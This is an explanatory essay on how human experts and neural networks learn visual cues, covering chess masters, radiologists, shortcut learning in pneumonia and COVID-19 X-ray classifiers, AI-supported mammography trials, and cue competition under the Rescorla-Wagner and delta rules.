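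Several differences could explain why this failed when the chick-sexing sheet had worked so well. A sexer makes one decision from one contrast in one place, whereas the liver features vary by degrees, appear in several places, and may be informative only in combination. The experts also reasoned about how the image had been produced. If they noticed, for example, that the operator had set the machine's amplification too high, this affected which cues they considered next. A list of features doesn't convey this knowledge. Experts' descriptions may also be incomplete. The chick-sexing sheet depended less on such a description, because Biederman and Shiffrar relied on Carlson mainly for the location of the bead and worked out the contrast themselves by comparing the pictures.

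None of these studies compared a minute of explanation with an hour of practice on the same images, so any rule for choosing between them is tentative. Explanation seems to work better when a single visible contrast decides most cases and learners are unlikely to find it alone. Practice with feedback is more useful when the thing to recognise takes many forms that are hard to describe, as fractures do.

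People often need both instruction and examples. A chick sexer can learn the usual contrast from a diagram but still has to see examples of the rare types. Marris and colleagues also cite a study of appendicitis in CT scans, in which novices stayed further behind the experts when their feedback was only verbal than when it included annotations. For the livers, people may need medical knowledge or far more than 400 examples, and we can't tell which from the experiments.

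### What chess masters see

Researchers can use chess to study what experts perceive without asking them to describe it. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them. After looking at a board for five seconds, the masters he tested could also put about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back in the right places.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the three players placed roughly 16, 8 and 4 pieces correctly at the first attempt. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master evidently did not have an exceptional memory for where objects are.

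Chase and Simon proposed that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory has room for about five items, a master who recalls 20 pieces must be storing four or five in each. The researchers looked for the boundaries between chunks by timing players as they rebuilt a position. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to be related, for instance because one defended the other, and a longer pause suggested that the player was starting a new chunk.

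They also believed that practice turns "slow, conscious deductive reasoning" into fast perception. Horsey holds that cues people learn consciously stay conscious, so experts must acquire the fast, automatic ones separately. The recall experiments don't settle this, because they compare players who already differ in skill instead of following individual players as they learn.

Stronger chess players remember random boards slightly better than weaker players do. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only three players. That was too few to support the claim, repeated in textbooks for years, that experts lose their whole advantage on random boards. A difference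 of 400 points in chess rating corresponds to recalling about five more pieces from a real position but only about one more from a random board.

In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) found that experts in other fields, including music and programming, also recall random material from their field better than novices do. Skill correlated .41 with recall of random material, or .29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. This supports the idea of chunks, because a random board will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and experts know more groups. But most of a master's advantage depends on the board resembling ones the master has studied.

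Eye tracking shows how early this knowledge takes effect. Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, used pairs of chess problems that differed only in whether one piece was a bishop or a knight. This swap put the best move in a different part of the board, so the region that was relevant in one version was irrelevant in the other. Any preference for the relevant region had to come from understanding the position. Experts found the best move 93% of the time and novices 52%. When they found it, both groups had spent more time looking at the relevant region overall, but only the experts already favoured it within their first five fixations (the brief pauses of the eye between movements).

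Gaze is only a rough guide to attention, though. In the *It Takes Two* experiments, novices looked straight at the chess piece they had to identify, while experts looked beside the pieces and at the centre of the board. Presumably they could take in several pieces from there. Marris and colleagues discuss the idea of training novices to follow an expert's gaze, but a novice who looked at the same spot might see much less.

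### When a familiar solution hides a better one

An expert's attention can also go to the wrong place. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. He then gave them a similar-looking puzzle where that method failed but a simpler one worked. Many said it was impossible, although people who had not done the earlier puzzles solved it easily. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

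*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a version for chess experts. The players had to find the shortest forced win in a position that contained two. One was a five-move win that every good player knows, and the other was a less familiar win in three moves. All the players soon saw the familiar win and said they were looking for a shorter one. Those who failed to find it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the familiar win but left the short one. Weaker players saw only this second position.

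| Skill level | Found the short win with both available | Found it with only the short win available |
|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar win was on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. Those levels are 600 rating points apart, or three standard deviations. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3 points in 100 games.

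In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked the eyes of other Candidate Masters to find out why. Players who said they were searching for a better solution kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they had already found. As far as anyone can tell, they weren't lying. They didn't notice that their first idea was still directing their attention. This is a more serious limit on what experts can report than a chick sexer's difficulty in naming a cue, because these players gave a clear but wrong account of their search.

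The effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 novices a problem in which the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move. In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. In the first problem, the experts who found the best move looked at the familiar move less and less, while the experts who chose the familiar move kept looking at it.

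It therefore seems to matter that the familiar move is good enough, although only one problem tested this. The colliding-balls students who kept using exit speed were in a similar position, since exit speed gave them the right answers throughout practice. But the chess players knew enough to find the better move, and did so once the bishop had ruled out the familiar one. A student who relies on exit speed, or a network that relies on grass, may never have learned the better cue.

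## What do radiologists see in an X-ray, and what do neural networks use instead?

Unlike a chess player, who can see every piece, a radiologist reading a chest X-ray doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a tumour may appear only as a faint patch behind a rib. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) report in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* that radiologists get about a third of abnormal images wrong, judged against an expert consensus. In everyday practice, where most images are normal, the error rate is about 4%.

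Some neural networks trained on the same kinds of images relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, or on a letter in its corner.

### The first glance and the search

Many accounts of radiological skill begin with a fast first impression. In Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine's model, the radiologist takes in the whole image at once and compares it with a learned template of normal anatomy. Where the image differs from the template, the radiologist looks more closely and then decides whether the difference matters.

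Expert radiologists can identify subtle abnormalities in chest X-rays and mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing the image for only a quarter of a second. When Kundel and colleagues tracked the eyes of people reading mammograms, the readers looked at 67% of the cancers within the first second. Turning mammograms upside down makes experienced radiologists less accurate but doesn't affect trainees in this way, so radiologists seem to learn something about the layout of the whole image with experience.

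Other researchers think the first impression contains no information about location. Karla Evans and colleagues gave experts half a second to look at an X-ray of the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other one. The experts did better than chance at telling that something was wrong, though the image contained no tumour to locate. Researchers call this impression the gist of abnormality.

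It is less clear that the first glance helps the search that follows. In experiments that Waite and colleagues describe, people saw either a chest X-ray or a meaningless pattern for a quarter of a second, then searched the X-ray through a small window that moved with their eyes. Radiologists found just as many nodules (small round growths) without the preview, and psychology students did better without it. CT scans are also a problem for the theory, because they consist of many slices, and no single slice gives an impression of the whole. Experts can probably get the gist of an image at a glance, but this may not explain most of their advantage.

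Expert radiologists' eyes generally reach an abnormality sooner and with fewer pauses than those of novices, who spend time on prominent structures such as the heart even when they are looking for nodules in the lungs. But experts don't follow the fixed routes that textbooks recommend. Radiologists learn to compare the left lung with the right, but in one study they used fewer than 4% of their eye movements for that comparison.

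Looking in the right places isn't enough for an accurate diagnosis either. In another study, radiographers, who take X-rays but don't diagnose from them, moved their eyes much as senior radiologists did but were less accurate. Training networks on radiologists' gaze may therefore not be enough to make them accurate.

Radiologists also have to know what to dismiss. A chest X-ray flattens the body, so normal structures at different depths overlap, and their combined shadow can look like a nodule. Waite and colleagues warn that people who know the textbook description of a nodule may still mistake these shadows for nodules.

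Claudia Mello-Thoms and colleagues studied such mistakes by measuring the fine and coarse detail at the places where people looked in mammograms. The spots that experienced readers wrongly reported as cancer had much the same measurements as the real cancers they reported. Trainees' false alarms differed measurably from their correct detections. The trainees seemed to rely too heavily on an available feature, how much a spot stood out, and less than experienced readers did on how it compared with the rest of the breast.

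### Forty-five minutes of practice

If experts compare each image with a template of normal anatomy, people who learn the normal images well should become better at detecting abnormal ones. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 20 undergraduates with no medical training. The students classified microscope images of skin as normal or as showing one of four types of disease. After each answer, the training program gave the correct category and highlighted any diseased area. It stopped showing a category once a student had identified it correctly three times in a row, within a time limit. Training took about 45 minutes on average.

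The students then saw each image for half a second, followed by a scrambled picture to interrupt further processing, and said whether it was normal. The researchers measured performance with a quantity called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, F is the share of normal images that they call abnormal, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Random guessing gives a d′ of zero. The students reached 1.06, which corresponds to about 70% correct for someone who favors neither answer. They scored 1.03 on new images, so they weren't just remembering individual pictures. Even when they said they were guessing, they scored 0.68.

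Students who needed fewer normal images to complete that category were better at detecting abnormality later, at least when they said they knew the answer. The number of normal images they needed accounted for 44% of the variation between them, while the number of abnormal images had no detectable relationship with later performance. The result fits the template theory well, but it is a correlation among 20 people, and the researchers didn't test whether extra practice with normal tissue helped.

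### Tumour or background?

The skin experiment shows that novices can pick up a gist quickly, but it doesn't show which part of the image they use. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) tested this by cutting up the X-rays.

They trained 60 adults with no medical background over four days. On each trial, a person saw two chest X-rays, one with a lung tumour and one without, and clicked on the one they thought had the tumour. The program showed the correct answer. The person then clicked where they thought the tumour was, and the program outlined its actual position. Some people practised on 30 X-rays with tumours and 30 without, and others on 60 of each. Everyone did 720 trials, so people with the smaller set saw each X-ray twice as often.

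In the tests, people saw one image at a time and said whether it came from a patient with cancer, without being told if they were right. Each image was a whole X-ray, a small square containing the tumour, or the background with that square removed. The researchers cut matching squares from the normal X-rays, so that people couldn't use the hole to tell which patients had cancer.

The table gives average d′ across the experiments, weighted by the number of people in each.

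| What people saw | Practised images, before training | Practised images, after | New images, before training | New images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.04 | 1.08 | −0.02 | 0.81 |
| Tumour only | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Background only | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

After training, people could often tell that an X-ray they had practised on came from a cancer patient, even when the tumour was missing from the image. They had evidently memorised details of particular images, such as a slightly darker rib cage. This didn't help them with the backgrounds of new X-rays, on which they hardly improved.

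They had also learned something more useful, because they improved substantially on whole X-rays they had never seen. They had probably learned to use the contrast between the tumour and the tissue next to it. The small squares helped only a little, so people weren't relying mainly on the look of the tumour by itself. When Sha and colleagues gave 12 people a square twice as wide, which included some of the surrounding tissue, performance improved on both practised and new images. But on new X-rays with the faintest tumours, people said "cancer" no more often than on normal ones.

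Memorising backgrounds does not help with new X-rays, even ones from the same collection, so it is not a shortcut. People who practised on 30 pairs improved more on the images they had practised on than people who practised on 60, but the two groups did about equally well on new images.

The experiment doesn't show that people resist shortcuts either. As far as Sha and colleagues could tell, the backgrounds contained no general sign of cancer that the novices could have learned as a shortcut. If every X-ray with a tumour had come from a hospital with its own style of lettering, the novices might have learned to recognise the lettering instead. The program kept showing them where the tumour was, though, which would have given them some protection against this.

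### Pneumonia and the hospital

A similar situation arose when Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. Of these images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

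The area under the curve, or AUC, measures a network's accuracy. It is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the 0.931 could have come from recognising the hospital. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other images that do. The rule ranks a pair correctly if only the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai, wrongly if only the other one is, and has to toss a coin if both come from the same place. Its AUC is therefore

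a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b)

With the pneumonia rates above and the sizes of the two test sets, a is about 0.92 and b is about 0.20, which gives a score of 0.86. When Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on the real test images, it scored 0.861.

The rule is useless within a single hospital because it would give every image the same score. The network's AUC also fell when the researchers tested it on each hospital's images separately, to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Both values are still well above chance, so the network had learned something about pneumonia too.

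Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Metal markers that technicians place in the field of view were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

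A network that can recognise a hospital may not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it would, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
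|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from did not predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on the ordinary test and on the Indiana images. The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the ordinary test, but it did not improve on the Indiana images. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia while keeping the overall pneumonia rate constant. The Indiana figures are rather uncertain, since only 39 of those images had a pneumonia label, but the pattern on the ordinary test is clear.

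Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward images had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% of the emergency ones.

### COVID-19 and a letter in the corner

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease perfectly.

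DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. Their first collection combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with the NIH's 112,120 negative ones. In the second, which they expected to be safer, both kinds came from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on either collection were almost perfect on new images from that collection and much worse on the other. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on one collection and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other.

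A fall like this could have other causes. For example, images from publications may show unusually obvious disease. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish X-rays as positive only where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler networks had the same problem.

To find out which features the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that technicians add to mark the patient's left or right side. A saliency map can only suggest which features a network uses, so they then edited the X-rays.

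The researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. In the positive image, it fell only from almost 100% to about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had a much smaller effect. When the researchers moved the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images, the estimated odds of disease rose more than 600-fold. These are individual examples, but they show that a medically irrelevant change could alter the output enormously.

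DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network at another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam passed through the body from front to back, at hospitals they weren't trained on. If either feature is correlated with COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that relies on it will seem to have learned to recognise the disease. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital is still a reason to look for a shortcut.

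Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the data had made a large difference, while changing the network's design had made little. The researchers recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

Other work supports the emphasis on data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single feature, such as sharpness or contrast, predicts the label. The networks found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

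### When AI helps radiologists

Networks may still help radiologists. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

The Swedish breast screening trial included almost 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, radiologists used Transpara, a convolutional network that scores each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for them to check.

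*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after screening had missed them. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come with more false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

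The improvement came mostly from additional cancers found at screening. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Based on these counts and the detection percentages, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. Perhaps many of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could still save lives, but the trial's two-year follow-up can't show how often it does.

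Recognising the hospital would help a network much less in a screening programme, because women with and without cancer attend the same clinics and have the same examination. Testing the pneumonia network within Mount Sinai alone would be similar. The screening network also didn't make the final decision. A radiologist read every examination and could dismiss a mark that the software had put in the wrong place.

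The trial tested whether the combination of software and radiologists worked, not which features the software used. Transpara could still rely on a shortcut that works in Sweden, and the result doesn't guarantee the same benefit with different scanners or patients.

A recent British study shows how much a change of setting can matter. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on examinations of 115,973 women from 2015 and 2016. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. (These figures are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the study also counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later.) But the system recommended recalling 10.9% of women examined on a newer scanner model, and 6.3% of those examined on an older model from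 the same manufacturer.

When the researchers ran the system alongside normal care at 12 London sites in 2023, it initially recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked women with cancer above the others about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, but its cut-off for recommending a recall was too low for the new data, so the researchers had to raise it.

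This doesn't prove a shortcut, because a change in patients or equipment can shift a network's scores even when it relies on real signs of cancer. The human readers' results changed too. The COVID-19 networks had a more serious fault, since they got much worse at ranking patients, which changing the cut-off can't fix. But a fall in AUC still needs further investigation. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 on its original data to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution.

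### What each learner is given

Radiologists already know things that a set of labelled images leaves out, such as that pneumonia is in the lungs and that a technician added the letter in the corner. Zech and colleagues gave their network X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, with labels for pneumonia and other findings. They point out that shrinking an X-ray removes some of the fine detail radiologists use, which may make a network depend more on everything else.

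The labels were also less certain than they appear. Software had extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. The network was therefore learning to predict what a radiologist would write, which doesn't always match whether the patient was ill.

Radiologists usually have some information about the patient as well. Waite and colleagues describe an analysis of 16 studies in which clinical information helped readers detect more disease without raising more false alarms. To diagnose pneumonia, for example, doctors need the patient to have matching symptoms as well as an X-ray that shows signs of it.

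A doctor might reasonably use the hospital as evidence too, and suspect pneumonia more readily at Mount Sinai if a third of the X-rays there show it. But a doctor who moves to Indiana can find out that pneumonia is rarer there, while a network with fixed weights will keep applying what it learned from the old rates. A doctor who already knows that a patient is on a high-risk ward wants the network to assess the lungs. If its score mostly reflects the ward, the doctor may be misled into counting the same evidence twice.

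Extra information can mislead radiologists as well. They sometimes repeat a mistake from an earlier report or stop searching after finding one abnormality. Radiologists who expect many abnormal images search longer and become less confident that normal images are normal.

Follow-up can correct some of these mistakes. Radiologists who specialise in one part of the body are more accurate there than general radiologists, and Waite and colleagues suggest that one reason is prompt feedback from other specialists. Many radiologists don't get such feedback regularly. Engineers can also give networks better evidence than a radiologist's report. Kelly and colleagues tested their network against 39 months of follow-up, which included cancers that the human readers had missed.

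Medical knowledge is especially useful when a feature results from the diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a network might do well at many hospitals, since they all use chest tubes, but it could miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and don't have a tube yet. A radiologist knows that the tube comes after the diagnosis, but the images and labels used to train the network don't record that order.

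## Why can an easy cue stop a better one from being learned?

A chest tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapsed lung it treats. A network could in principle learn to detect both, so it isn't obvious why learning about the tube should make it worse at recognising the collapsed lung. Experiments on dogs and rats suggest a reason. When two cues appear together, learning about one can reduce how much an animal learns about the other. Psychologists call this cue competition, and their best-known equation for it is also one of the simplest rules for training a neural network.

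### Overshadowing in dogs

In Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, experimenters taught dogs to salivate at a signal by following it with food, or with weak acid in the mouth. In lectures published in 1927, Pavlov described an experiment in which a dog felt cold and a touch on its skin at the same time, followed by acid. Later the touch alone made the dog salivate, but the cold alone did not, even though dogs easily learn to respond to cold when it is the only signal. Pavlov said the touch overshadowed the cold.

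The effect seemed to depend on how strong the two cues were. A whistle and a tone that sounded equally loud to people each produced 19 drops of saliva in a minute. When the experimenters paired the same whistle with a quieter tone, the whistle produced seven drops in half a minute and the tone produced one.

The dogs had still learned something about the weaker cue. In a further experiment, researchers sometimes presented the stronger cue alone without a reward, and kept rewarding the combination. The stronger cue lost its effect on its own, but the combination worked as well as before, so the weaker cue must have been contributing.

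### Blocking in rats

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, gave one of the cues a head start. His rats pressed a bar for food. From time to time a light, a noise or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. A frightened rat presses less, so Kamin measured fear with a suppression ratio:

B / (A + B)

B is the number of presses during the signal and A is the number in the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the signal made no difference, and zero means the rat stopped pressing. Each group contained between 8 and 20 rats.

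| First phase | Second phase | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 shocks after light and noise | .05 |
| 16 shocks after noise | 8 shocks after light and noise | .45 |
| 24 shocks after noise | None | .44 |

Rats that already feared the noise reacted to the light much like rats that had never been shocked after seeing it. Kamin called this blocking.

Kamin had expected the noise to occupy the rats so fully that they wouldn't notice the light, but they did. Of 153 rats, 106 showed less fear when he first added the light than on the previous trial, and only 17 showed more. The rats also learned about the light quickly when it signalled a change. When Kamin stopped the shocks as soon as he added the light, the ratio was already .31 on the second trial without a shock, compared with .02 for rats that heard the noise alone without a shock.

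Kamin proposed that animals learn about a cue only when the outcome surprises them. The noise already predicted the shock, so the rats had no reason to learn about the light. When he added the light and also made the shock four times as strong, the ratio fell to .14, which means the rats now feared the light. Rats that received the stronger shock throughout had a ratio of .36, so the effect came mainly from the change in the shock.

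Kamin suspected that overshadowing was blocking on a shorter timescale. His rats learned to fear the light faster than a quiet noise. After eight trials with both together, they strongly feared the light (suppression ratio .03) but barely feared the noise (.42), perhaps because the light already predicted the shock before they had learned much about the noise. With a stronger shock, rats learned quickly about either cue and the overshadowing disappeared, so they could evidently hear the noise when the light was on.

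### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into an equation, which Navarro, in *RW1972*, sets out. After each trial, the strength V_i of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

Here α_i is the cue's salience, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the total strength the outcome can support, which is zero if the outcome doesn't happen. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present and represents what the animal expects. The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is the same for every cue present.

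This explains blocking, because if the noise already has a strength of λ, the error is zero and the light gains no strength. A stronger shock raises λ and creates a new error, so the rat can learn about the light. The larger λ may also explain why the stronger shock removed overshadowing. The quiet noise would still get only a small share of λ, but that share could now be enough to stop a rat from pressing.

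Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who were electrical engineers, had published essentially the same rule in 1960 for training a network with one layer. Such a network multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. If the right answer is y, the squared error on one example is

½(y − Σ w_j x_j)²

The slope of this error with respect to w_i is −x_i(y − Σ w_j x_j), so with a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent is

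Δw_i = η x_i (y − Σ w_j x_j)

Engineers call this the delta rule, or the least-mean-squares rule. If x_i is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, the rule is the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule with equal saliences. Widrow and Lehr, in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, relate it to backpropagation, the method that trains networks with several layers.

A cue's salience depends on the size of its input. Suppose a cue has the value s when it is present, and its weight is w. It contributes V = sw to the output, and each step changes V by η s² times the error, so the cue's salience is s². Doubling s quadruples the salience. Spreading a cue over several inputs also makes it more salient. A patch of grass that fills four pixels has four times the salience of a mark that fills one equally bright pixel, because four weights grow at once. In a one-layer network, a cue's availability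 can therefore be defined exactly as the sum of its squared input values.

*The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes how psychologists have also applied the rule to people, including to how they learn categories and judge correlations. Dawson (2008) compared the rule with the perceptron, an early one-layer network. The two are formally equivalent, but they can predict different results for the same conditioning experiment because their step-by-step procedures differ.

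### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a learner sorts pictures into two groups, coded as +1 and −1. Each picture has two cues, and each cue is +1 or −1 depending on which group it points to. In training, both cues are always right. The salient cue has a salience of 0.4, and the weaker cue 0.1. Both start with zero strength, and the learning rate is 0.5.

On the first picture the error is 1. The salient cue gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2, and the weaker cue gains 0.05. Their strengths now add up to 0.25, so the error on the next picture is 0.75 and the gains are 0.15 and 0.0375. After ten pictures the strengths are about 0.76 and 0.19.

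The cues share the error, so the salient cue always gains four times as much as the weaker one. The salient cue ends with 80% of the total strength and the weaker cue with 20%. If a conflict test then sets the salient cue to +1 and the weaker cue to −1, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the learner follows the salient cue. The weaker cue would have reached full strength on its own.

More training of the same kind can't change this result, because there is no error left to learn from. Similarly, the students who practised on collisions where exit speed gave the right answer had little error to learn from.

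A less salient cue can still dominate if it is learned first. If the learner trains on the weaker cue alone until its strength is 0.9, the two cues can gain only 0.1 between them once they are trained together. The weaker cue ends at 0.92 and the salient one at 0.08, so the learner follows the weaker cue in the conflict test. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel looking for fallen fruit. In a season when a fruit tree has no smell, the squirrel learns to find it by its shape. It later fails to learn about the tree's smell, even though the smell is more salient. Kamin likewise found that a weak cue could at least partly block a strong one if rats learned the weak cue first.

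### A salient cue that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose the salient cue is right on only 90% of the pictures, while the other cue is always right. The saliences are 4 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.01.

At the start, a cue's average growth depends on its salience and on how much more often it is right than wrong. For the salient cue this is 4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.2, and for the reliable cue it is 1 × 1 = 1. The salient cue therefore starts growing 3.2 times as fast. As the strengths build up, the average changes per picture become

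ΔV_salient = 0.04 × (0.8 − V_salient − 0.8 V_reliable)

ΔV_reliable = 0.01 × (1 − 0.8 V_salient − V_reliable)

Both changes are zero only when the salient cue has a strength of 0 and the reliable cue has a strength of 1.

| Pictures seen | Salient cue | Reliable cue |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

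The learner would follow the salient cue in a conflict test until it had seen about 147 pictures. But the cues disagree in one picture in ten, and the large errors the learner makes on these pictures weaken the salient cue and strengthen the reliable one. With enough training, the salient cue's strength falls to zero.

Training can correct a learner that relies on a salient cue only if that cue is sometimes wrong. In an early example, Pavlov's dogs stopped responding to the stronger cue after it had sometimes appeared without a reward. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned about the light as soon as it marked a change in what followed the noise.

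This depends on training for long enough. A trainer who stopped after 100 pictures would see 90% accuracy, but the learner would still prefer the wrong cue.

It also depends on the reliable cue being perfect. If that cue is right 95% of the time, and the two cues make unrelated mistakes, the strengths settle at about 0.67 for the reliable cue and 0.32 for the salient one. The learner keeps using the salient cue because it helps on pictures where the reliable cue fails. The pneumonia network was probably in this situation. The hospital, the signs in the lungs and the labels were all imperfect, and knowing the hospital reduced the network's error. To reduce the hospital's weight to zero under this rule, the trainer would need data in which the hospital doesn't predict pneumonia at all.

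The rule also assumes that the learner already has both cues as inputs. A deep network has to learn its features during training, which can make the competition between cues more uneven.

### Attention that changes with experience

The Rescorla-Wagner rule fixes each cue's salience, so two cues that always agree keep the same shares of associative strength however long training lasts. Pavlov also reported that overshadowing did not depend on the amount of training. But Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite later experiments in which overshadowing weakened with extended training, and others in which it weakened when the cues lasted longer or predicted the outcome less well.

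In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, blocking happens because a predictable shock stops producing learning. Blocking might instead come from a change in attention to the cue. In 1975 Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals learn to pay more attention to the cue that best predicts the outcome, and less to cues that predict it no better than the others present. On his account, Kamin's rats learned to ignore the light because the noise was already the better predictor.

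Pearce and Hall (1980) took almost the opposite view. They held that an animal stops attending to a cue once it knows what the cue leads to, and attends more when the consequences are uncertain.

How serious a shortcut becomes depends on which theory is right. Under Mackintosh's theory, when two cues always agree, the salient cue would gain even more than 80% of the strength, because its early lead would draw more attention to it. When the salient cue is sometimes wrong, attention would favour it at first and later move to the reliable cue.

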